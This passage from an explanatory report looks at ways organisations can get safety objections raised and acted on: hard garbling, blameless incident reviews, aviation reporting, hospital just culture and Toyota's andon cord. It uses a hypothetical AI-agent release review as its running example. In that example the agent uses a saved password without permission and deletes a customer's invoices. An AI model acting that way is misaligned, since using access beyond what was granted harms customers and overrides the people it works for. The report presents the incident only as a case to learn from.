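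Nobody can make the reviewer obey the die. A reviewer who has no objection and rolls a 1 may prefer to say "no", since a "yes" could cause trouble. If everyone in that position says "no", only people with real objections say "yes", and they can no longer attribute their answer to the die. They may then stop saying "yes" as well, so Chassang and Zehnder (2024) argue in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* that randomised response should in theory work no better than a direct question.

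Hard garbling avoids this problem by letting a computer add the false answers:

1. Before anyone answers, the computer randomly selects some people, say 20 percent, whose answers it will record as "yes" whatever they say.
2. The organisers explain the rule to everyone, including the managers who will see the results, but nobody learns whom the computer selected.
3. Each person answers. The computer records every "yes" as "yes". It records a "no" as "no" unless it selected that person.
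4. The organisation sees only the recorded answers and corrects the total for the ones that the computer added.

The correction is simple. Let t be the share of people who meant to object, g the share of "no" answers that the computer changes, and y the share of recorded objections. The recorded objections include everyone who meant to object and a fraction g of everyone else, so y = t + g(1 − t). Rearranging gives

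t = (y − g)/(1 − g).

If g is 20 percent and the company records objections from 36 percent of people, the share who meant to object is (0.36 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 20 percent. Among 100 people, 20 meant to object and the computer added the other 16 objections.

If the list of recorded objections leaks, a manager who picks a name from it has a 56 percent chance of picking someone who really objected. If only 5 people in 100 had objected, the list would have about 24 names and the chance would be 21 percent. Hard garbling therefore protects objectors most when real objections are rare, but a recorded objection is then also weaker evidence that anything is wrong.

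Another reason the method encourages people to report is that saying "no" is no longer completely safe. The computer may record an objection anyway, so a person with a real concern has less to gain from hiding it. But this also puts people without concerns at some risk, because managers who do not understand the method may blame a reviewer who never objected.

Chassang and Zehnder tested these ideas in laboratory experiments with 720 students in Lausanne. Hard garbling produced more informative reports than direct questions, as they had predicted. Randomised response did better than predicted, but participants behaved more as the theory predicted when they could learn from others' experience. Randomised response might therefore work in a single survey but fail at a company that uses it before every launch. The experiments also included false accusations, which caused a small but lasting bias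 in the estimated effects.

### A trial in two garment factories

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested hard garbling in a phone survey of 2,245 workers at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned workers to answer either direct questions or questions under hard garbling, with a rate of 20 percent. The interviewer still heard each worker's real answer, so the garbling protected workers only from people who might see the records later.

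| Type of harassment | Reported in the comparison group | Increase with hard garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

The latest abstract from Boudreau and colleagues gives the same results. The relative increases are so large partly because very few workers reported harassment when interviewers asked directly. The comparison group had about 400 people, so 1.5 percent is only about six. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in reports of physical harassment runs from about 2 to 7 percentage points, or from about 1 to 8 with the more cautious standard errors that Boudreau and colleagues (2024) used in a presentation. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

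Workers might have reported more for reasons unrelated to the garbling. The hard-garbling script told them that it was "safe to report an issue", while the direct-question script did not. Interviewers later asked everyone directly about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. If the reassurance had caused the increase, it should have affected those answers too, but it had no detectable effect on them. Confusion may also have played a role, since about 9 percent of workers in the hard-garbling group got at least one question about the method wrong. Counting all of those workers as "no" still leaves an increase of 3.8 percentage points in reported physical harassment.

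The interviewers also didn't ask some workers about their team and supervisor, to make their answers harder to trace. In an earlier draft, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022) found that this raised reports of threats by 39 percent and of physical harassment by 279 percent. In the 2023 version, the effect on threats had disappeared, and the effect on physical harassment had fallen to 188 percent and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. According to the latest abstract, removing team identifiers does not increase reporting. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect, but they give little reason to expect one.

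A larger trial could help explain why hard garbling works. Its analysis plan, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025), reports that two smaller surveys have already reproduced the main result. The researchers planned to survey 5,377 workers and compare direct questions with garbling rates of 1 and 20 percent, with assurances of confidentiality more similar across groups than before. If 5 percent of workers have something to report, 84 percent of recorded reports would be real at the 1 percent rate, but only 21 percent at the 20 percent rate. Workers who understand this and want real protection should report more at the higher rate. To see whether garbling leads to false answers, the researchers also planned to ask about fatal accidents, which they could compare with newspaper reports. The trial's registry entry (Boudreau, 2026)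 gives March 2026 as the planned end date and lists no results.

These findings apply only partly to safety reviews. A worker who reports a slap is describing an event, whereas a reviewer who objects to a release is making a technical judgment, which may be sincere but wrong. A method that produces more objections might therefore produce more mistaken ones too. The reviewer also has to explain the problem, which can reveal who they are. If only one reviewer has studied how the agent uses passwords, for example, colleagues can guess who wrote an anonymous note about passwords.

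### What a garbled objection could trigger

A review panel is also much smaller than a factory. Suppose a company uses a garbling rate of 20 percent on a panel of five, and all five want to approve the release. The computer has a 67 percent chance of recording at least one objection. If one recorded objection were enough to block a release, the company would block about two thirds of the products to which nobody objected.

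The computer could instead select exactly one of the five reviewers each time. The factory trial used a similar method, selecting two of every ten workers, because it makes the estimates more precise. On the panel, two recorded objections would prove that somebody had really objected. But they would also narrow the possible objectors to two people, and anyone who had heard the panel's discussion could probably guess which one it was.

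Garbling works better with a larger group. Suppose the company surveys 100 employees who worked on the AI agent and orders a second review if it records at least 29 objections. If nobody objects, the computer has only a 2 percent chance of producing enough objections to trigger the review. If 20 people object, the chance of a review is about 99 percent. But this rule would usually miss a serious problem that only one or two engineers had noticed.

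Isolated objectors may be common. In the garment factories, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that when one worker on a team was willing to report a given type of harassment, the chance that at least one teammate would also report it was between 8 and 17 percent. A rule that required two reports before anyone investigated would therefore have missed most cases. Safety concerns may be less isolated, since several reviewers may read the same test results.

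Whatever the rule, a garbled report is weak evidence, and the response has to reflect that. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that a garbled report of harassment could justify sending a manager to a training seminar or doing a more thorough yearly review, but not firing the manager. For a product, garbled objections could reasonably trigger a second review by people from another division, or the two extra weeks of testing that the reviewer wanted on Monday, but they could not justify cancelling the product or disciplining its manager. They also can't replace formal dissent, because nobody can answer an objection that comes without reasons and that the computer may have generated.

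The company would have to order the second review whenever the recorded objections called for one, even if the product team insisted they were all random. If it investigated only the real objections, each investigation would reveal that someone had objected. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) likewise concludes that a successful policy cannot respond fully to the reports it receives. It recommends first getting people to complain, then strengthening the response without making it more revealing. But a strong response can attract abuse. If garbled objections could delay a launch by six months, a rival team might object just to cause the delay.

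A company with small panels could conceal which releases drew objections, rather than which reviewers objected. An independent office could order a second review of every release to which a reviewer had privately objected, and of a random 20 percent of the others. If reviewers objected to 10 percent of releases, 28 percent of all releases would get a second review, and only 36 percent of those reviews would follow an objection. The product team would not know whether its second review was random. The random reviews would also serve as re-checks, like the unannounced visits in Gujarat. Neither field trial tested this arrangement, and it would not protect a reviewer who had already argued openly against the launch.

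### Training people to speak up

Training is simpler because it doesn't change pay or reporting systems. Hospitals have tried it in simulated operations, where an actor playing a colleague does something dangerous and researchers watch to see whether the participant objects.

In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*, Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught trainee anesthesiologists to question a doubtful decision twice and then seek help if the answer was still unsatisfactory. The trainees challenged senior doctors more effectively in a simulation after the lesson than in one before it. But the study had no control group, so the trainees may have improved simply because they had already been through one simulation.

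Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised experiment with practising anesthesiologists in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*. Those who attended a workshop on speaking up did not challenge their colleagues significantly more than those who did not attend. One of the obstacles participants described was uncertainty about the problem, which a lesson in how to phrase an objection does not remove.

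The experiment was small, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. A simulation also removes most of the career risk, since participants don't have to work with the actor afterward. The workshop had no clear effect even under those conditions, which is discouraging. But an anesthesiologist may have only seconds to find the right words, while a safety reviewer can often take a day to write them down. Training in what to say may therefore matter less for safety reviewers, and how executives respond may matter more.

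### Appointing a critic

A company can also assign someone to be devil's advocate for the day and argue against the release, whatever they privately think. The product team has less reason to resent a colleague who was only following instructions, so objecting should do less harm to that person's career.

But the same instructions may make the argument less persuasive. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that a sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking in a group than someone playing devil's advocate, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate held the view being argued. In a related experiment, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, Nemeth, Connell and colleagues (2001) found that a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more arguments for the position they already held.

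Hard garbling has a similar trade-off. Both methods protect objectors by making it unclear whether they mean what they say, but this also gives others a reason to take their objections less seriously.

A devil's advocate may still be better than no critic at all. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. Nemeth and colleagues studied how people think in temporary groups, where sincere dissenters had no careers to protect. They did not study whether a company releases fewer dangerous products. In a real review, sincere critics may stay silent, so the choice may be between an appointed critic and none. If the reviewer on Monday is willing to object openly, the vice-president should hear that objection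 rather than appoint a devil's advocate in its place. If nobody objects, an appointed critic could at least bring up the second test run and how little it proved.

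## Reporting counts and surveys: what blameless incident reviews change

A blameless incident review takes place after a launch has gone wrong, whereas an appointed critic speaks up beforehand. After such a review, staff might report more problems, the same failure might recur less often, or reviewers might block more releases. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, engineers may report twice as many faults while nobody fixes them, or a team may fix every fault that caused an outage while its reviewers remain just as reluctant to delay a launch.

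### From aviation to software

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. In response, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to fund a national system for reporting such incidents, which NASA has run since April 1976.

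Psychologists and engineers had meanwhile begun to study human error as a problem of system design. James Reason published the leading book on the subject, *Human Error*, in 1990, and Lucian Leape, a pediatric surgeon, soon applied these ideas to medicine. Sidney Dekker contrasts an old view, in which careless people cause failures, with a new view, in which a person's mistake is a symptom of wider problems. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem*, a guide for software companies, recommends the new view.

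John Allspaw brought blameless incident reviews to a wide software audience in 2012 with *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a Kitchen Soap blog post about the online marketplace. He describes a cycle that starts when a company punishes an engineer for an outage. Other engineers then trust their managers less and withhold details, so managers know less about how people really do the work. Hidden faults remain and cause the next outage. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, reason in much the same way, and *Postmortem Culture* describes their practice.

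### Reviewing a bad approval

Suppose the reviewer in the Monday meeting gives in and approves the AI agent. Nine days after the launch, the agent uses a saved password without permission, opens a customer's accounting system and deletes 1,200 invoices. An engineer withdraws the release, and the customer restores the invoices from a backup. A review along the lines that Google and PagerDuty recommend would go roughly like this:

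1. The company checks whether the incident needs a review. Google's teams agree on triggers in advance, such as any loss of data or an engineer having to withdraw a release. The deleted invoices qualify automatically, so nobody has to accuse a colleague to start an inquiry.
2. Someone writes a timeline. PagerDuty advises starting before the incident and working forward, because people who work backward from the damage tend to think that it was easy to foresee. This timeline starts with the first safety test.
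3. Each participant describes what they did, what they saw, and what they expected and assumed at the time.
4. The group looks for contributing causes. PagerDuty suggests asking "what" and "how" questions, since "why did you approve it?" pushes people to defend themselves.
5. The group agrees on actions. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), in *Postmortem Action Items*, recommend giving each one an owner and wording it so that everyone can tell when it is finished. "Add an automatic check" is better than "make sure engineers check".
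6. Senior engineers look for gaps in the draft. The team then shares the final version widely inside the company and stores it where later teams can find it.

A report that assigned blame might read:

> The safety reviewer knew that the agent had used passwords without permission and approved it anyway. The reviewer should have insisted on more testing. We have reminded all reviewers to be more careful.

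All of this may be true, but it doesn't explain why a competent person approved the release. The next reviewer will face the same kind of test report and the same pressure. A blameless report might read:

> The agent misused a password in 3 of 200 test tasks. After the product team rewrote its instructions, it did so in 1 of 200. The test report called this a 67 percent improvement and did not mention that the true rate could still be as high as 2.8 percent. The reviewer wanted two more weeks of testing but expected the vice-president to refuse. The review form had only "go" and "no-go" options. Within two weeks, the head of testing will add a margin of error to every safety result. The head of the review office will add a "more testing" option that reviewers can choose without the vice-president's consent. The product manager will make sure the agent cannot use a saved password until the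 user confirms.

The reviewer's wish for more testing appears only in the blameless version. Mentioning it means admitting to having signed against their own judgment, which few people would do if they expected punishment. It also makes the vice-president's conduct part of the explanation, so the reviewer needs to feel safe describing pressure from someone senior, as well as having a promise that their own mistake won't be punished.

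Causes found this way can be far from the original mistake. InfoQ's *Blameless Post-Mortems* describes an outage that began with a faulty change to the network settings at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitHub's published review listed six fixes, none of which concerned that change.

### Honest error, risky habit and recklessness

Google's reviewers assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. That is a useful starting point for an inquiry, but it is not true of everybody. Just culture adds a way to deal with the exceptions. *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, a 2025 article on hospitals, separates three kinds of behavior and recommends a different response to each. Applied to a safety reviewer, they might look like this:

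| Behavior | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The reviewer takes the drop from 3 cases to 1 as proof of a fix | Change the test report |
| Risky habit | The reviewer reads only the summary page, as most colleagues do | Coach the reviewers |
| Recklessness | The reviewer knows that nobody ran a required test and signs anyway | Consider discipline |

The response depends on the behavior, regardless of the damage that followed. If two reviewers skip the same page and only one of the products causes harm, both need the same coaching. Companies find this hard to do after a large loss, when customers and journalists may demand that someone be punished. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* (2025) notes that when people know the outcome, its severity changes how they judge the same behavior. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2011) looked for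 avoidance of this "severity bias" as one attribute of a just culture when it assessed ten hospitals.

It also matters who decides what behavior is acceptable. Allspaw wants the engineers who do the work to tell the organisation where the limit is, because managers can't work that out on their own. This makes sense for technical habits, since only other reviewers know whether reading the summary page is normal. But colleagues who share a bad habit may excuse it, and *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding* warns that different professions may disagree about what is acceptable. The vice-president who pressed for the launch would be the worst choice, because he or she would gain by calling the reviewer reckless. A small panel with one experienced reviewer and someone from outside the product division would have less to gain from either answer.

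Critics say many software companies have dropped the line altogether. Stay SaaSy's *Blameful Post-Mortems*, a blog post on managing software companies, argues that blamelessness suits aviation, where failures are rare and terrible and regulators enforce the lessons. It contrasts this with software, where most outages are short and frequent and teams sometimes forget the fixes. The post recommends assigning fault for every incident to one person or team, usually with mild consequences or none, and firing people who hide information.

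Allspaw had already argued in 2012 that blameless reviews do not excuse engineers from responsibility, because the people who made the mistake have to explain it and help prevent the next one. That obligation is real, but it would hardly deter someone who keeps ignoring the rules. Stay SaaSy has a stronger argument about unfinished fixes, where a named owner is useful and easy to check. The proposal works less well for private doubts. Logs usually show who changed a setting, so an engineer can't easily hide it. But if the reviewer wanted two more weeks and never said so, no log will show it, and a threat to fire people who hide information won't get the reviewer to disclose it.

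PagerDuty is also skeptical of complete blamelessness. It cites J. Paul Reed's argument that the urge to blame is too deep to remove, and that people should notice it and correct for it instead. On that view, the vice-president may still feel angry with the reviewer but should let someone else lead the review.

### Aviation's bargain with people who report mistakes

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which grew out of the TWA crash, has more precise protections for reporters than most companies do. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the terms. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can send NASA an account of what happened. NASA stamps the part of the form that carries the pilot's name, returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy, and deletes other identifying details from the report. The FAA may not use the report to take action against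 the pilot.

The FAA may still hear about the mistake from someone else. It can then formally find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
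- The pilot can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The FAA chose NASA to receive the reports because it thought people would report more freely to an agency that does not enforce the rules. The FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. A company could imitate this by sending reports to an office that has no say in appraisals or promotions.

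The protection does not cover serious damage. NASA forwards reports about accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. Few people would accept a waiver for a pilot whose mistake had killed passengers, though withholding it may look like the severity bias that a just culture should avoid. The rule still protects reports of near misses, which are the most useful. Investigators could learn the same lesson from the crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 as from the crew that hit it, and the surviving crew could explain what they had misunderstood.

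A similar rule might help a reviewer who has second thoughts. Suppose three days after approving the AI agent, the reviewer realises how little the second test proved. If the company waives penalties for people who report a doubtful approval within 10 days and before anyone is hurt, the reviewer has a good reason to speak up while engineers can still withdraw the release. Without the waiver, the reviewer may think it safer to stay quiet.

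### Counting reports

The ASRS received an average of about 400 reports a month early on and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026 it usually received more than 10,000 a month and had collected over 2.3 million in total. Hardly anyone would voluntarily report their own mistake if they expected to lose their licence for it, so these numbers suggest that reporters trust the promise of protection.

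It is less clear how much of the growth is due to that trust. The form is now online, airlines can forward reports from their own internal systems, and NASA added a form for drone operators in 2021. The system has offered some protection from penalties since it began, so there is no earlier period without that protection for comparison.

A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) describes a voluntary reporting program in the part of the US Air Force that handles transport and refueling. The program received 688 reports in fiscal year 2024 and was heading for about 543 in 2025, a 21 percent drop that the magazine treats as a cause for concern. In a program for charter and other private aviation, reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025),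 from the foundation that runs the program, offers several explanations, including less air traffic after the winter, safer flying and less willingness to report. Recorded violations fell from six to none over the same months, which could mean that pilots were flying more safely or that they had stopped admitting to violations.

To be useful, a report also has to lead to a change. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts based on ASRS reports, or roughly one for every 280 reports. It also credits the system with considerable influence on a 1981 rule that bans nonessential activities in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. These results are better evidence of the system's usefulness than the number of reports, but they don't show how many accidents it prevented, which NASA calls "unknowable".

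### What hospital staff say about blame

Hospitals have tried harder than most organisations to measure blame. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) provides a safety questionnaire that hospitals give to their staff. *Table 6-2. Composite-level Comparative Results* gives early results from 381 hospitals. On average, 43 percent of answers about non-punitive response to error were positive, the lowest score of 12 measures. About a decade later, Physician's Weekly (2018) reported a score of 45 percent and that just over half of staff felt their hospital held mistakes against them.

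The rise in the score from 45 to 64 percent is poor evidence that blame has declined, because the questionnaire changed in between. The 64 percent comes from the 2024 survey of 284,036 people at 445 hospitals, as reported in *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores* by AONL, an association of nursing leaders. Famolaro, Hare and colleagues (2021), in *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0*, explain that the new version has different wording, and that its measure of "response to error" also covers learning from mistakes and supporting the staff involved. A hospital that runs good training after errors could score higher than before without punishing anyone less. AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* adds that hospitals volunteer their data and do not represent all US hospitals.

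In *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (2018), the physician Marc Edwards tested whether just culture programs were responsible for any improvement. Edwards surveyed 270 US hospitals and combined their answers with public quality ratings and the AHRQ results. Of these hospitals, 211 (78 percent) had adopted just culture. More than half reported a positive impact, and 27 percent saw no effect. Yet Edwards found no association between adoption and the quality ratings, and no improvement in non-punitive response to error.

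Reporting did not seem to depend on adoption either. Only 25 of the 270 hospitals named self-reporting among their top three ways of finding cases for doctors to review, and those hospitals were no more likely to have adopted just culture. The 33 hospitals that rated their program's impact as strongly positive had somewhat better reviews of doctors' work, but someone enthusiastic about one hospital program may also rate the others generously.

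Edwards compared hospitals without assigning the programs at random, and "just culture" meant different things at different hospitals. HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals* reports that some hospitals treated it as a separate program and others as a set of principles for nurses only. At one hospital, union leaders expected it to lead to more punishment. A well-run program might still work, but announcing one evidently has little effect.

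Managers may not notice when a program fails. Their scores for non-punitive response were about 20 percent higher than those of other staff. The vice-president in the Monday meeting could sincerely believe that the company never punishes anyone for an honest mistake, while the reviewer believes that it does. A company that wants to know whether its reviews are blameless should therefore ask the reviewers and report their answers separately from managers'.

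### Newer hospital studies

A training experiment in Cairo produced much more encouraging results. In *From blame to learning*, Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) gave 70 head nurses eight sessions on just culture over a month and surveyed 400 staff nurses before and after. The staff nurses' average score for silence about safety problems fell from 31.8 to 19.7, on a scale from 9 to 45. They also said they reported errors more often.

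These are very large changes for a month of training that the staff nurses did not attend. The study had no control group, and Badran and colleagues did not count the error reports the hospital received. Nurses who knew their bosses had just taken a course on openness may have felt they should give more open answers. The published breakdown of knowledge scores also accounts for only 50 of the 70 head nurses. Manager training looks worth testing properly, but this study can't show that it worked.

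*Just culture and its influence on nurse interns' willingness to report near-miss, events* (Dwidar, Fakhry and Abdel-Hamed, 2025) also measured attitudes instead of actions. It surveyed 163 trainee nurses about their willingness to report, which may differ a good deal from what they would do after a real mistake. The ICE Community repeats a claim that committed hospitals can improve their rate of punitive responses by as much as 35 percent in a year. That figure is a best case, and one of the people behind it is an executive at a company that sells just culture programs.

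The most useful summary, *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026), reviews 44 studies, published since 2021, of how hospitals respond to staff after incidents that harmed or could have harmed patients. Staff at hospitals with a just or supportive culture generally suffered less distress and recovered better. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so staff who were coping well may simply have viewed their hospital more favorably. Forty of the 44 measured distress or recovery. One measured whether staff disclosed errors, and none followed people over time to see whether a better response led them to report more incidents or speak up more.

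Reducing distress is a good reason to treat people fairly after a mistake, even if doing so has no effect on safety. Fair treatment could also affect later decisions. In *Changes in Nursing Practice Among Clinical Nurses After Experiencing a Patient Safety Incident* (2025), nurses who perceived a just culture reported fewer defensive changes in their work after an incident, meaning changes that mainly protect the nurse. A safety reviewer might similarly become defensive by blocking every product that resembles the one that failed. If the same pattern holds for reviewers, blameless reviews could reduce unnecessary blocks.

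### Do the same failures happen again?

Google says it is confident that its incident reviews have led to fewer outages, but it gives no figures. Its services and engineering tools also changed over the years, so even a clear fall in outages would be hard to attribute to the reviews.

Incident reviews can prevent a repeat only if someone carries out the agreed actions. Lunney and colleagues, who worked at Google, examined thousands of reviews and found that the most common shortcoming was a lack of follow-up. Google ranks each action by the risk that the failure will recur without it. Engineers close high-ranked actions faster on average, but some of the important actions still open are almost as old as the trivial ones. Apparently, urgent fixes that aren't made soon can wait about as long as minor ones.

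Etsy dealt with this by putting such actions before an engineer's other work, "including shipping product", according to InfoQ. This rule is strong because an old failure can delay a new launch. Google requires at least one high-priority action after every outage that users notice, and its executives regularly check on progress. For the deleted invoices, the company could refuse to relaunch the agent until the product manager had added the password confirmation, which would be easier to enforce than a promise to add it soon.

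Incident reviews may help partly through what people learn from them, even when no action follows. *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill* reports that 91 percent of respondents to an industry survey thought the core purpose of these reviews was to collect fixes. It then describes three months of observing 12 engineers in three teams at one company, who also used old reviews to correct their understanding of how systems and teams depended on each other. In one case, a security engineer had disabled some options in a shared piece of networking software, and days later another team's release caused an outage. The review showed that the security team did not know which versions of the software other teams were using, so the company began to track them and the security team started contacting teams with old ones.

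This could prevent many related failures, including some that nobody has seen yet. But the study covers only one company, which the author chose because it already performed well, and does not compare outages before and after.

That company met the standard for high performance in the research program DORA's State of DevOps reports, the best-known surveys of software teams. DORA compares teams on measures such as how often they release software and how often a release causes a failure. The failure rate is a more direct measure of safety than a count of incident reviews, but respondents describe their own teams, and a team with a healthy culture may also have better engineers. A low failure rate also wouldn't show how much the reviewers contributed to it.

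### Do reviewers block more releases?

NASA counts reports, Google describes its procedures, and the hospital surveys measure opinions. Neither Edwards nor Badran and colleagues counted decisions to stop anything. None of this shows whether blameless reviews make reviewers block more releases, or whether the releases they block are the dangerous ones. Blameless reviews might even lead reviewers to block fewer releases, since a reviewer who no longer fears blame for a bad approval may approve more readily.

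Google tells one encouraging story about an engineer who launched a change that unexpectedly took down a critical service, then reversed it so quickly that the outage lasted only four minutes. Colleagues gave the engineer two small bonuses, and thousands of people, including the company's founders, applauded at a company meeting. They could see both the outage and the quick reversal, whereas a reviewer who blocks a release before launch has no outage to point to.

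A company could study the question directly by giving randomly chosen review panels blameless reports on earlier bad approvals before each decision, while the other panels work as usual. The main difficulty is getting enough reviews. If the reports raised blocks from 5 to 8 in every 100 reviews, the company would need about 1,060 reviews in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 100 reviews a year, this would take one company more than 20 years, so several companies would have to pool their records.

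## Workplace observation: stopping as a routine act

Reviewers seldom block a release, but workers on a car assembly line may report a hundred problems a day, so it is much easier to see what makes the workers willing to stop. Some hospitals and software companies have also tried to make stopping frequent, easy and expected. Most of the evidence comes from people who watched or ran these workplaces, and little of it includes a comparison group.

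### Toyota's andon cord

A Toyota assembly worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button. According to Toyota UK's *Andon*, the system takes its name from a Japanese word for a paper lantern, because the signal lights up a board above the line. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) describes what should happen, roughly as follows:

1. A worker cannot finish a task properly, for example because a seatbelt fitting will not screw in.
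2. The worker pulls the cord. The signal tells the team leader where to go, and the line keeps moving.
3. The team leader arrives before the car is due to leave the station, which may be less than a minute later.
4. If they can fix the problem in time, the line never stops.
5. If they can't, the line stops when the car reaches a fixed point.
6. The team looks for the cause afterward, so that the problem does not return.

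Even a full stop usually affects only one segment of the line. Lean Blog (2024) explains that small stocks of cars between segments let the other segments keep running.

The worker only has to ask for help, and the line will then stop unless someone deals with the problem. A safety review usually works the other way round, since the launch goes ahead unless somebody argues successfully for a delay.

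*The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) gives figures for NUMMI, a California factory that General Motors and Toyota opened together in 1984. Its head of manufacturing estimated that workers on the final assembly line pulled the cord about 100 times a day and that the line stood still for about 30 minutes per shift. With two shifts a day, that is an average of 36 seconds of lost production per pull.

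In the best-known comparison, the BBC's *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007) reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. Gemba Academy, citing Toyota's virtual tour, puts Georgetown at 5,000 pulls a day, or about 2.5 per vehicle. The two Georgetown figures may cover different years or different kinds of pull, but both are far above Ford's.

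It is hard to believe that a new truck plant had only two problems a week, but a low number of pulls can also reflect good quality. NUMMI's head of manufacturing treated a gradual fall in pulls as a sign of better quality, and Gemba Academy quotes Taiichi Ohno, who developed much of Toyota's system, as saying that a line that never stops is either extremely good or extremely bad. As with blocked releases, the count is hard to interpret without some measure of the defects that got through.

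### Copying the cord without the response

Ford had tried to copy more than the cord, according to an account by Jeffrey Liker, who has written widely about Toyota, in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007, since updated). Ford worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before Dearborn opened, and created team leaders who would be free to answer the cord. Ford's finance department then compared the plant with one in Kentucky that built similar trucks without team leaders. It threatened to abolish the role unless its value was proven, and the role later disappeared.

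Schifferes blamed the two pulls a week on generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Liker agrees that mistrust mattered but considers it an incomplete explanation. Liker also believes the system would have worked with more time, but admits this is impossible to prove. Both explanations are plausible, since mistrust makes people afraid to pull the cord, and there is little point in pulling it without a team leader.

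Toyota's methods did not automatically remove the fear. According to Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024), Fujio Cho, who ran the Georgetown plant in its early years, was most surprised that workers there were afraid to pull the cord. At NUMMI, a team leader told Adler that managers had begun to rush over and restart the line, sometimes without asking what was wrong. The team leader suspected people upstairs were calculating who had caused the lost time. Adler's later interviews suggest the problem was temporary.

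Staff shortages can have the same effect. In an anonymous review from 2019, an employee at a truck factory in Toyota's corporate group wrote that team leaders were usually filling in at workstations and could not help their teams. Lean Blog rightly warns that such reviews don't establish how a plant operates, but a safety office could easily have the same problem when everyone is busy with the next launch.

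A company that wanted a cord for its release reviews would therefore need someone to respond when it was pulled. Suppose the reviewer of the AI agent could call a testing specialist as soon as the second run of 200 tasks came back. The specialist would have two days to determine whether the new instructions had helped. If two days weren't enough, the launch date would move automatically, without the reviewer having to win an argument with the vice-president on Monday.

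### Patient safety alerts at Virginia Mason

In 2002, executives from Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle visited Toyota and saw a worker stop the production line. Cathie Furman, who became the hospital's head of quality, thought colleagues would have screamed at a nurse who did the same. That autumn the hospital introduced its own version, the patient safety alert. Virginia Mason Institute's book chapter *Safety Crusade* tells the story from the executives' side.

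Every employee may raise an alert by phone or online. They also have a duty to do so and to halt any activity that could harm the patient further, according to Relias Media's *Alert system helps stop error before it harms*. The hospital sorts alerts by severity:

| Alert | Typical problem | Deadline for resolving it | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Serious harm, or a risk of it | 24 hours | About 1% |
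| Orange | Less severe, often involving several departments | 72 hours | About 8% |
| Yellow | A slip or hidden fault with no immediate danger to life | One week | About 91% |

A senior executive goes to the scene of a red alert and decides whether anyone should stop working while the hospital investigates. In the early years, an executive who thought an alert unjustified needed Furman's agreement to dismiss it, and Furman passed doubtful cases to the chief executive.

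One case did a lot to persuade staff that the hospital would back them. A nurse refused to start a patient's chemotherapy because the patient had not had two tests the protocol required. The doctor told her to go ahead anyway. She called the head of cancer services, who supported her, and the doctor then phoned the nurse and berated her. The hospital put the doctor on leave, and senior executives thanked the nurse in person. The nurse could base her refusal on the protocol, and the hospital's response showed her colleagues that a doctor who ignored it could lose more than a nurse who followed it.

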